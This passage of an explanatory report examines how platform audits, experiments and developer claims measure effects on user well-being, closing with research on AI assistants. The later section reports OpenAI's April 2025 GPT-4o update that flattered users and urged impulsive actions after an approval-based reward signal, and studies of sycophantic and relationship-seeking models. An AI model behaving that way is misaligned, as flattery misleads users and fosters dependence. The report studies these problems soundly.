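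*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first published yearly audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and finds that auditors checked the same duties inconsistently and with little technical depth. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial accounting. They inspected documents, interviewed managers, and watched and sometimes repeated procedures to confirm that the right controls existed at the time of the audit. This method works for a payroll system, which will probably do the same thing next week, but it is less suited to a recommender, whose output changes with every user and every retraining.

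A platform's own account of its system can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research that found TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only whether explanations existed would have missed the error.

Solarova and colleagues' study covers duties on explaining recommendations, advertising to minors and using sensitive data in advertising. It doesn't cover how auditors judged measures against mental health risks, which are harder to check. They recommend adding tests with simulated users, which would detect more, but still only about what users are shown.

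Researchers could learn more from a platform's internal data, which might include surveys and holdouts, but access has been slow to arrive. Rules for requesting non-public data took effect only in October 2025. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

The European Commission made two other preliminary findings in 2026, both about addictive design. In February it found that features such as infinite scroll could push TikTok's users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission found that Meta hadn't adequately assessed the risks of Instagram's and Facebook's design to physical and mental well-being, and that the company's existing measures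 hadn't dealt with them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective screen-time breaks and a recommender less focused on engagement.

Meta rejects the accusations, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July decision contestable. Both companies could be fined up to 6% of annual turnover if the findings become final. The findings don't establish how much the changes would help users. The DSA obliges platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission can find a breach without measuring users' well-being before and after.

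### How an audited number can improve while the harm stays the same

Once a regulator judges a platform by a number, the platform has a reason to improve the number by the cheapest means. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse one cheap method. Suppose an auditor runs a detector that scores each recommended item from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and then takes the average over everything the platform recommends:

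audit score = sum of (share of recommendations × detector score)

A harmful post often has several versions, with different wording, captions or thumbnails, and a detector may catch one version and miss another. In this invented example, one in five recommendations is harmful and everything else scores zero.

| Version the platform shows | Harmful share | Detector score | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
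| Original wording | 20% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | 20% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Switching to the reworded version cuts the platform's audit score by almost 90% but doesn't change how much harmful material users see.

Burnat and Davidson fix this by grouping versions that mean the same thing and giving every version the highest score in its group. The reworded post then also scores 0.90, and the audit score stays at 0.18 whichever version the platform shows. This also limits how large the harmful share can be. If every harmful item has at least one version that scores 0.90 or more, the harmful share can't exceed 0.18 / 0.90, or 20%. With the original scoring, the auditor can rely only on the lowest score of any harmful version, 0.10. If a platform got its audit score down to 0.18, the ceiling would be 180%, which places no limit on the harmful share.

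The guarantee depends on grouping and labelling the items correctly, and it doesn't cover new versions that the platform invents later. Burnat and Davidson tested the method only on artificial data. Their approach also requires the auditor to publish the protocol in advance, which lets others check the result, whereas the Commission keeps its methods secret for fear of gaming. A regulator could get some of both benefits by publishing its definitions and keeping the test accounts hidden.

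A platform can also meet a rule's definition without manipulating anything. The DSA bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but its definition of advertising covers only what someone has paid the platform to promote. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports on three pairs of TikTok accounts run for ten days, each pair consisting of a supposed minor and an adult with the same interests. Among the 7,095 videos collected, formal adverts shown to the minors had no detectable link to the minors' interests, but promotional videos by influencers and brands were linked to them. That link was five to eight times stronger than the one for formal adverts shown to adults, and it was strongest where the creator hadn't labelled the video as promotional. Three pairs is a small sample, but an auditor who counted only formal adverts would have reported full compliance.

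### What Meta must now measure

The most detailed duties to check whether safety features work now come from a settlement with Meta that a federal judge in California approved on 26 August 2026. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that it covers the claims of 47 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* describes it as a deal with 29 states, the number that sued together in 2023. The District of Columbia and three territories also joined. Meta denies the allegations but will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, about $5 billion of which depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube coming under similar obligations.

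Instagram and Facebook will by default limit teenagers to two hours a day across both apps, not counting messages or videos 22 minutes or longer, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a supervising parent can loosen these limits. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, including on their own posts, interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and offer them a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Several of these features had been optional or easy to dismiss, but will now be defaults that teenagers can't simply switch off.

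PPC Land's reading of the agreement and the clauses quoted by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, describe what Meta has to measure.

| Duty | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Regularly evaluate how often teenagers meet unsuitable content and harmful experiences | Exposure |
| Give the auditor data on the 60- and 90-minute pauses, separately for heavier users | Behaviour |
| Have an outside body test the age checks every year | Share of minors classed as adults |
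| Let an independent auditor review the changes and report every year | Whether Meta has carried them out, and any serious weaknesses |

Meta pays the auditor but chooses it jointly with a committee of states. The auditor has access to raw data, internal documents and staff, and if it finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. To be presumed compliant on the pauses, Meta has to assess how well they work, consider changes and record why it did or didn't make them. The auditor should therefore receive the kind of figure that Meta never disclosed about its break reminder, which fewer than 2% of teenagers used.

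The public will learn much less. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026) that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor must publish an executive summary of each report, without confidential material. PPC Land expects the first summary more than a year after the settlement. Meta also announced an independent foundation to research social media, with access to data from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement, so the states may be unable to require it.

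The settlement bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. This could apply if Meta reported how many teenagers keep a feature on without saying how few ever turned it on. The ban covers only statements made after the settlement took effect, a majority of the states' committee must agree before anyone enforces it, and the auditor has no role in checking compliance.

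EFF objects that all this measurement means closer surveillance of teenagers for ten years, and that the agreement shifts decisions from teenagers to parents and Meta. The measurement does reduce teenagers' privacy, and some of it collects information about exposure that a well-designed survey could supplement with less monitoring. None of the required measurements in the table covers mood, sleep, loneliness or whether teenagers think the limits have improved their lives.

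Those duties also don't include a comparison group. If every teenager in 47 states gets the limits at about the same time, a later change in exposure or mood could have other causes. Teenagers in Florida, which hadn't joined when the judge approved the deal, might serve as a rough comparison if Meta leaves their apps unchanged. Meta could get better evidence by introducing the daily limit at different times in randomly chosen areas before the February 2027 deadline, and asking teenagers in each area the same questions. Assigning whole areas would also capture the effect of friends going offline at the same time.

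## How do effects change after the first weeks?

A platform usually tests a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, but the change may stay in place for years. In that time its effect can grow, fade or reverse.

Effects change partly because users learn. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the search engine Bing deliberately gave some people less relevant results, they worked harder at first, rewording their searches to find what they wanted, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

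The recommender changes too, because platforms keep retraining it on recent behaviour. If a new feature leads someone to watch different videos this week, those views affect what the recommender selects for them next month, even if the platform has removed the feature by then.

Finally, people in a test affect people outside it. Their clicks help train the recommender that ranks everyone else's feed, and their friends see what they post. Some effects appear only once a change reaches most people. For example, publishers adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking weights, and students valued quitting TikTok very differently if their classmates quit too.

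A simple formula shows how learning can reverse a result. Suppose a change has an immediate effect D, and users' learning eventually adds L. After t months:

effect = D + L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here h is the half-life, the time learning takes to reach half its final size. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) found that curves of this general shape are a reasonably good fit for changes in people's willingness to click on Google's search adverts.

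This table applies the formula to two invented changes, both with a half-life of two months. Fewer notifications immediately cut time spent by 1%, but learning eventually adds 1.6%. More clickbait immediately adds 0.5%, but learning eventually subtracts 1.4%.

| Time since the change | Fewer notifications | More clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.7% | +0.3% |
| 1 month | −0.5% | +0.1% |
| 2 months | −0.2% | −0.2% |
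| 3 months | 0.0% | −0.4% |
| 6 months | +0.4% | −0.7% |
| 12 months | +0.6% | −0.9% |

A firm that judged the two changes by time spent would reject the first and launch the second if it measured at week two, and do the opposite if it measured at month twelve.

### How often do results reverse?

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom said that effects rarely reverse over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months may still be too short for some changes, and the experts acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run long aren't typical.

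One of the main groups of exceptions is changes to content quality, which include many well-being changes. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a holdout group by three months. When Facebook tested weaker protections against clickbait, the effect on activity changed from a gain to a loss.

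More often, an effect keeps its sign but changes in size. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If that effect builds gradually from zero, the formula implies that a two-week test would show only 29% of it, so an eventual 1% loss of users would appear as a 0.3% loss. In an early Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

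### The sleep reminders that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app at night, and publicly presented it as a sign of its commitment to users' well-being. It recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the campaign.

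From 29 April to 6 May, the platform gave these videos a small boost in the ranking for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. Once a reminder appeared in someone's feed, the boost stopped for that person. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the remaining 90%. All of them had used the app on the first day. About 18% of the users in the boost group received a reminder, compared with 2% of those in the comparison group.

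During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost. Total use was 2.18% higher, or roughly two minutes a day for an average user, who spent about 1.8 hours a day on the app. A separate week-by-week analysis gives slightly lower figures for the campaign and also covers the period afterwards.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
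| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 weeks later | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No detectable change |

The increase in late-night use is statistically clear in every week. But the increase in total use is significant only at the 10% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign, and it is undetectable from the seventh week.

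Other results suggest that the experiment worked as designed. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign used it equally in both groups. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted recommender doesn't select, didn't change either. The reminders may also have worked for some people. Among users who hadn't been on the app late at night in the previous week, late-night use was slightly lower in the boosted group, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level.

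If the boost affected only the people who received a reminder because of it, their late-night use rose by about 93%. That is a very large effect for a single clip of under 30 seconds, so something other than the clip may have contributed.

### Did retraining cause the increase?

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign accidentally gave the recommender data on what some users liked. The recommender had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence about whether they would watch any. The boost produced that evidence, and the recommender then changed their feeds.

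In their model, the platform's estimate of a user's taste moves part of the way towards the truth:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

The platform gives new data a larger weight, ω, when they are more informative. Because updating takes resources, the platform changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than some threshold. Suppose that a user would like half their feed to be celebrity videos, the platform's estimate is 0.1, and the threshold is also 0.1. If data from ordinary viewing have a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.14 and the feed stays the same. If the campaign data have a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.30, and the feed changes and stays changed after the boost ends.

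The feeds changed even though the boost had directly affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in relative terms, up from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%. The shares of videos about cars and books fell by about 2%. The categories that gained most tended to be those already shown to fans of celebrity videos before the campaign.

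The researchers compared this explanation with several others.

| Other explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The clips were a novelty | Extra viewing centres on the clips and ends with them | It lasted for weeks and covered many topics |
| People grew fonder of the platform | More live-stream viewing too | No detectable change |
| The clips advertised celebrities | People watch more of the celebrity-related videos they are shown | They watched more of what they were shown across most topics, whether or not it was related to celebrities |
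| People formed a habit | More of the same viewing as before | The mix of topics changed |

The test for advertising is the most useful because it separates what the recommender showed people from how willing they were to watch it. But the case against habit as an explanation is weaker. The *Digital Addiction* experiment found that people who were paid to use their phones less kept using them less for weeks after the payments ended, so an increase might also outlast its original cause. If people also watch more gaming videos late at night, staying up later would change their viewing, and the recommender would adjust their feeds to match. The later nights would then have caused at least part of the change in the feeds.

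Two other details fit the retraining explanation less well than the rest. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of gaming videos did. The researchers expected the biggest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant.

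Nobody outside the platform observed the retraining. Luo and colleagues infer it from the feeds, and they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out advertising effects. The platform could test directly whether retraining caused the late-night increase by leaving the campaign week out of the training data for a random half of the treated users. If it did, the increase should fade faster in that half.

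The evidence that the campaign backfired is much stronger than the evidence about why. A one-week test would have been long enough to detect the rise in late-night use, but not to show that much of it would remain after the campaign ended.

The campaign failed to reduce late-night use, but the extra use doesn't prove that users were worse off, because the study didn't measure sleep, mood or whether people regretted their late nights. Some may have enjoyed videos that suited them better, while others may have gone to work exhausted.

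### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users spent less time on Facebook at first, but more than the control group after a year. A typical launch test would have been too short to detect the later increase.

Facebook described the experiment in a 2022 post called "Notifications: Why less is more". In the subtitle, the company credited the policy with increasing both user satisfaction and app use. Sigerson and colleagues don't report how much app use fell or rose, how many users were in the test, or any figures on satisfaction. The pattern in use is therefore better supported than the claim of greater satisfaction.

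The recovery might have happened because people paid more attention to notifications once most of them were worth reading. People who would have switched off notifications or left Facebook may also no longer have felt the need to. Either way, the extra time doesn't by itself show that users were better off, any more than it did in the sleep experiment. Facebook could treat higher use as a success because it wanted people to keep using the app, whereas the sleep campaign was supposed to reduce use.

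The notifications test weakens one argument against well-being changes. Managers at Instagram reportedly refused to turn on a safety feature for teenagers by default because they expected use to fall. The test suggests that such a fall can be temporary, so a firm may be rejecting a change that would not reduce use in the long run.

Instagram later cut notifications in other ways. Meta (2022) reported that choosing notifications by how much difference each would make, not just how likely people were to click, substantially reduced the number sent without lowering engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that sends fewer, more varied notifications and gets higher engagement rates. Meta said both systems improved users' experience, but the results it gave were about engagement.

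### How to measure slow effects

The most direct method is a holdout. Netflix periodically keeps some subscribers on an old version of its recommender while others get every improvement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes one such test, which covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025.

Holdouts can last much longer and measure more than use. For nine years, Facebook showed a random group of users no adverts in their feeds. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered money to deactivate their accounts to people in this group and to people who saw adverts. Across 53,083 users, they found no significant difference between the groups in how much people valued Facebook. The amount of money people would accept to quit is a flawed measure of their welfare, but the study shows that researchers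 can add a question about welfare to a holdout a platform is already running.

A holdout measures the total effect of a change. To find out how much of it comes from learning, Hohnhold and colleagues at Google added a second stage:

1. For about three months, one group sees the old version and another sees the new one.
2. Both groups then see the same version.
3. Because the versions are now identical, any remaining difference between the groups comes from what they experienced earlier.

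Suppose a version with more adverts gets 10% more clicks. When both groups return to the normal number of adverts, the people who had seen more of them click 3% less than the others. They have learned to ignore adverts, but the extra clicks had hidden this.

This method measures learning only at the end of the experiment. To track learning as it happened, the Google researchers also gave the new version to a different random set of people each day. These people's habits came from the old version, so comparing them with long-term users of the new version showed what the long-term users had learned by that day. The researchers found strong learning effects on phones, and Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half over two years.

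Giving both groups the same version of a personalised feed doesn't isolate what users have learned. In the weeks after the sleep campaign, both groups had the same ranking rules, but their feeds still differed because the recommender was drawing on different histories. To separate the users' learning from the recommender's, the platform would need to randomly split people again, removing the test period from some people's histories and leaving it in for others.

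### When the two groups affect each other

Ordinary A/B tests assume that the treatment doesn't affect the control group, but it can when both groups share a recommender. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test on a large recommender that promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. People in the control countries also watched more new content if their tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous. But if the shared recommender did cause the increase, the difference between the groups understates how much viewing would change if every country had the new version.

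In the sleep experiment, the same kind of leakage would have made the measured increase too small. The leakage was probably minor, because only 10% of users had the boost.

Shared data can also make the worse recommender look like the better one. Suppose one recommender shows only the videos that have done best so far, while a second keeps trying new ones. Some of the new videos do badly, and only the second recommender's users see those. But the successes enter the shared data, so the first recommender can show them too. The first may therefore do better in the test, then get stuck showing the same videos once it runs alone. In the model in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025), the first recommender's losses grow in proportion to time when it runs alone, but stay below a fixed limit when it shares data.

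Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits how firms already launch products. The firm gradually moves more users to the recommender that appeared to win the test and watches the average result across all users. If the average gets worse, the test probably picked the wrong recommender.

Other solutions change the test itself. A firm can train each recommender only on data from its own users, but this leaves less training data for each and may hurt the smaller group more. The method in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) pools the data and weights each record by how likely it was to come from each group.

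Randomising whole communities, such as schools or countries, is the only one of these methods that also deals with friends influencing each other directly. It requires many more people, because members of a community tend to be alike. The standard formula for the increase is:

increase in sample size = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of people in each community, and r is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With 500 students per school and a correlation of only 0.01, a study needs about six times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook, would then take about 26,000 students (53 schools) in each group instead of 4,360. That would be a big study for a university, but a platform used by a whole country's teenagers could easily run it.

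### What long tests cost

In long tests, engineers have to keep two versions running, and launch decisions take longer. The versions also change during the test, so after a year the difference between the groups may reflect a series of updates, and it can be hard to tell which of them mattered.

The more serious objection is that some users stay on a version the firm believes is worse. That belief may be wrong if it rests on two weeks of data, and if the firm launched the change for everyone, it would lose the comparison it needs to find out. But the objection grows stronger as evidence builds up, and when the change is meant to prevent serious harm. TikTok's decision to withhold a safeguard from some users, including minors, was much harder to defend than keeping some adults on an old notification system.

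A firm can limit the harm by keeping the holdout small, leaving out minors and people at particular risk, and agreeing in advance when to stop. It can also introduce a change in randomly chosen places first and everywhere else later. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations requires 39,200 survey answers per group. A platform with a billion users could get that many from a holdout of 0.04% of its users, even if only one in ten answered.

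Firms more often predict long-run results from short experiments than run long ones. The simplest method is to assume that if a change raises or lowers the number of daily users after a week, it will do the same after six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate methods often predict no better. Predictions based on comparing more and less active users, without an experiment, can be badly biased because people who use a service heavily this month would probably have used it heavily next month anyway. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several such methods sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

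Predictions also tend to work only for changes similar to those they were based on, and teams can game them. If people who are active on the seventh day usually stay for months, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise seventh-day activity without necessarily making users stay. The workshop experts concluded that a firm needs at least a few long experiments to know whether its predictions work.

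These methods were designed to predict business results such as revenue and daily use. Predicting users' well-being the same way would require a collection of long experiments that measured it, and very few exist. Platforms could start building that collection by surveying users in the holdouts they already run.

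## What is known about whether AI assistants serve their users' considered interests?

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now say in writing that they look beyond what users approve of in the moment. Whether they succeed is mostly unknown. In experiments, people prefer flattering advice even when it makes them less willing to make up after a quarrel. Few trials have lasted several weeks, and those were too small to detect modest effects. The figures developers publish come from testing how a model replies and don't measure how its users fare.

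### What the developers claim

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. As with feeds, a return visit shows only that someone expected the visit to be worth something.

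The same post introduced break reminders for long sessions. The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither fits a user who wants to stop because the conversation was useless. OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT would soon help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than answer for them.

OpenAI's fullest statement about considered interests is in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision built around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

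Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI as writing that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. According to OpenAI, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that they may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what the person would eventually decide as the person's actual decision.

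Like limits that people set for themselves, this leaves the judgement to the user. It is harder to say how much a model should press someone who has heard the warning and still wants to send the email. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also said its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) ("OpenAI updates its Model Spec"), a Chinese report that relays Reuters.

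Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its own account of user well-being in December 2025. The account focuses on conversations about suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Unlike OpenAI's two documents, it includes test results for specific models.

The developers' claims fall into the same four kinds as the platforms' did. For an assistant, exposure means what it tells people.

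| Claim | Kind | Evidence given with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wants to help people use their attention well, not hold it | Intention | The stated goal |
| OpenAI wants its models to help users reflect without deciding for them | Intention | The Model Spec |
| Anthropic's newer models flatter less and respond better to people in crisis | Exposure | Scores on test conversations |
| ChatGPT's reminders help people control their time | Behaviour | No figures on breaks taken |
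| People return to ChatGPT because it is useful to them | Well-being | No measure of how users fared |

### How OpenAI released a model that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it completely four days later.

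The problem started in training. OpenAI refines a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover several qualities, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

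The relative weights of these signals matter much as the weights in a feed's ranking formula do. Suppose someone asks whether they were right to shout at their sister, and the model produces two replies. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

| Reply | Main signal | Approval signal | Total if approval weighs 0.2 | Total if approval weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
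| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.40 |

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight on approval exceeds about 0.67. Unlike a feed's weights, which reorder existing posts, a reward signal changes how the model tends to answer everyone, including people who never press either feedback button.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. The new version generally did well on the company's standard test questions, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings came from the same buttons as the new reward signal, so they were a poor check on whether that signal had distorted the model.

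The best warning came from expert testers on staff who spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its change in tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

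OpenAI's written principles had not prevented this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. Published principles are useful as a standard for judging a model's behaviour, but they aren't evidence of how it behaves.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good. OpenAI was also adding tests for sycophancy. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and said some updates would first go to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had expected this one to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

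These changes would probably have stopped the April update. They might not stop a model that flatters people more subtly, since many users noticed this one within days, while a milder version could keep winning A/B tests. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but did not describe the measure. Its account of the episode also gives no figures on what happened to people who used the model during those few days, so it is much better evidence that measurement failed than of how much harm followed.

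### Why people rate sycophantic advice highly

Sycophancy is common in AI models, and the GPT-4o update was an extreme case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 widely used models on requests for personal advice. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer otherwise 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful or irresponsible actions.

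Two randomised experiments tested the effects of such advice. In one, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version on participants' answers, which were given on a scale from 1 to 7.

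| Outcome | Written dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but their willingness to apologise or make amends still fell by half a point, or 10%. In both experiments people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

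Part of the reason is probably that people like to think of themselves as decent, and a supportive answer lets them do so without changing anything. People may also not notice what the answer left out, because omissions are hard to notice when they see only one answer and a personal dispute has no agreed correct answer to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

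The version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people. It also found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder reported that making the model sound neutral and machine-like, or telling people that the answer came from an AI, did not reduce the effect on participants.

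The written disputes are the better evidence that sycophancy misleads people, because a crowd had already judged who was wrong. Nobody checked this in the live chats, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Both experiments also compared flattery with advice that challenged the user, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the flattery. They measured people's intentions immediately afterwards. Nobody asked participants a month later whether they had made up with the other person, or which model they would have chosen had they seen both answers.

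Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations to identify those that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, but tended to give low ratings when they appeared to have acted on what Claude told them.

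That last result fits the idea that people's approval can change once they see the consequences. It is far from proof, because the analysis used only the conversations, and the people who came back to complain may not be typical of those who took the advice. The study can identify only potential harm, since a transcript doesn't show how someone's life went afterwards.

### What happens over several weeks?

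*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials of continued chatbot use. Seven of the 11 researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

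The assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people talk to it more.

The trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because every participant used one. It could also have missed modest differences between the versions. Each of the three text and voice groups had about 327 people, so a simple comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, which is nearly four times the benefit of leaving Facebook.

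Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of how much an assistant behaves as if it wants a relationship, which is closer to what a developer controls. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they adjusted this tendency directly inside a model and ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, some lasting a month. The relationship-seeking models were more appealing at first, but their appeal declined with repeated use, while signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

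If people come to want a product more but enjoy it less, their return visits are a misleading sign of its value. OpenAI treats daily or weekly returns as evidence of usefulness, so it would count users' growing attachment as a success.

Companion chatbots don't always become a habit, however. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. They then asked 130 of them, 65 from each group, whether they had continued afterwards. In the word-game group, 62% had, compared with 22% in the chatbot group. By the follow-up, about 26 people were still playing word games and six were still using the chatbot.

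These people were assigned the chatbot and hadn't gone looking for a companion. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that anyone who tries such a chatbot gets hooked, but we can learn little from it about the lonely users critics worry about most. The higher figure for word games doesn't mean that the games harmed anyone, since people can keep playing because they enjoy it.

The trial that paid people to give up AI was less favourable, reporting less loneliness and more social contact among those who stopped. As in other deactivation studies, participants' expectations may explain part of this. Loneliness is also only one of the things an assistant might affect, and someone who gave up ChatGPT could be slightly less lonely but much slower at their job.

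### Is there evidence that assistants help?

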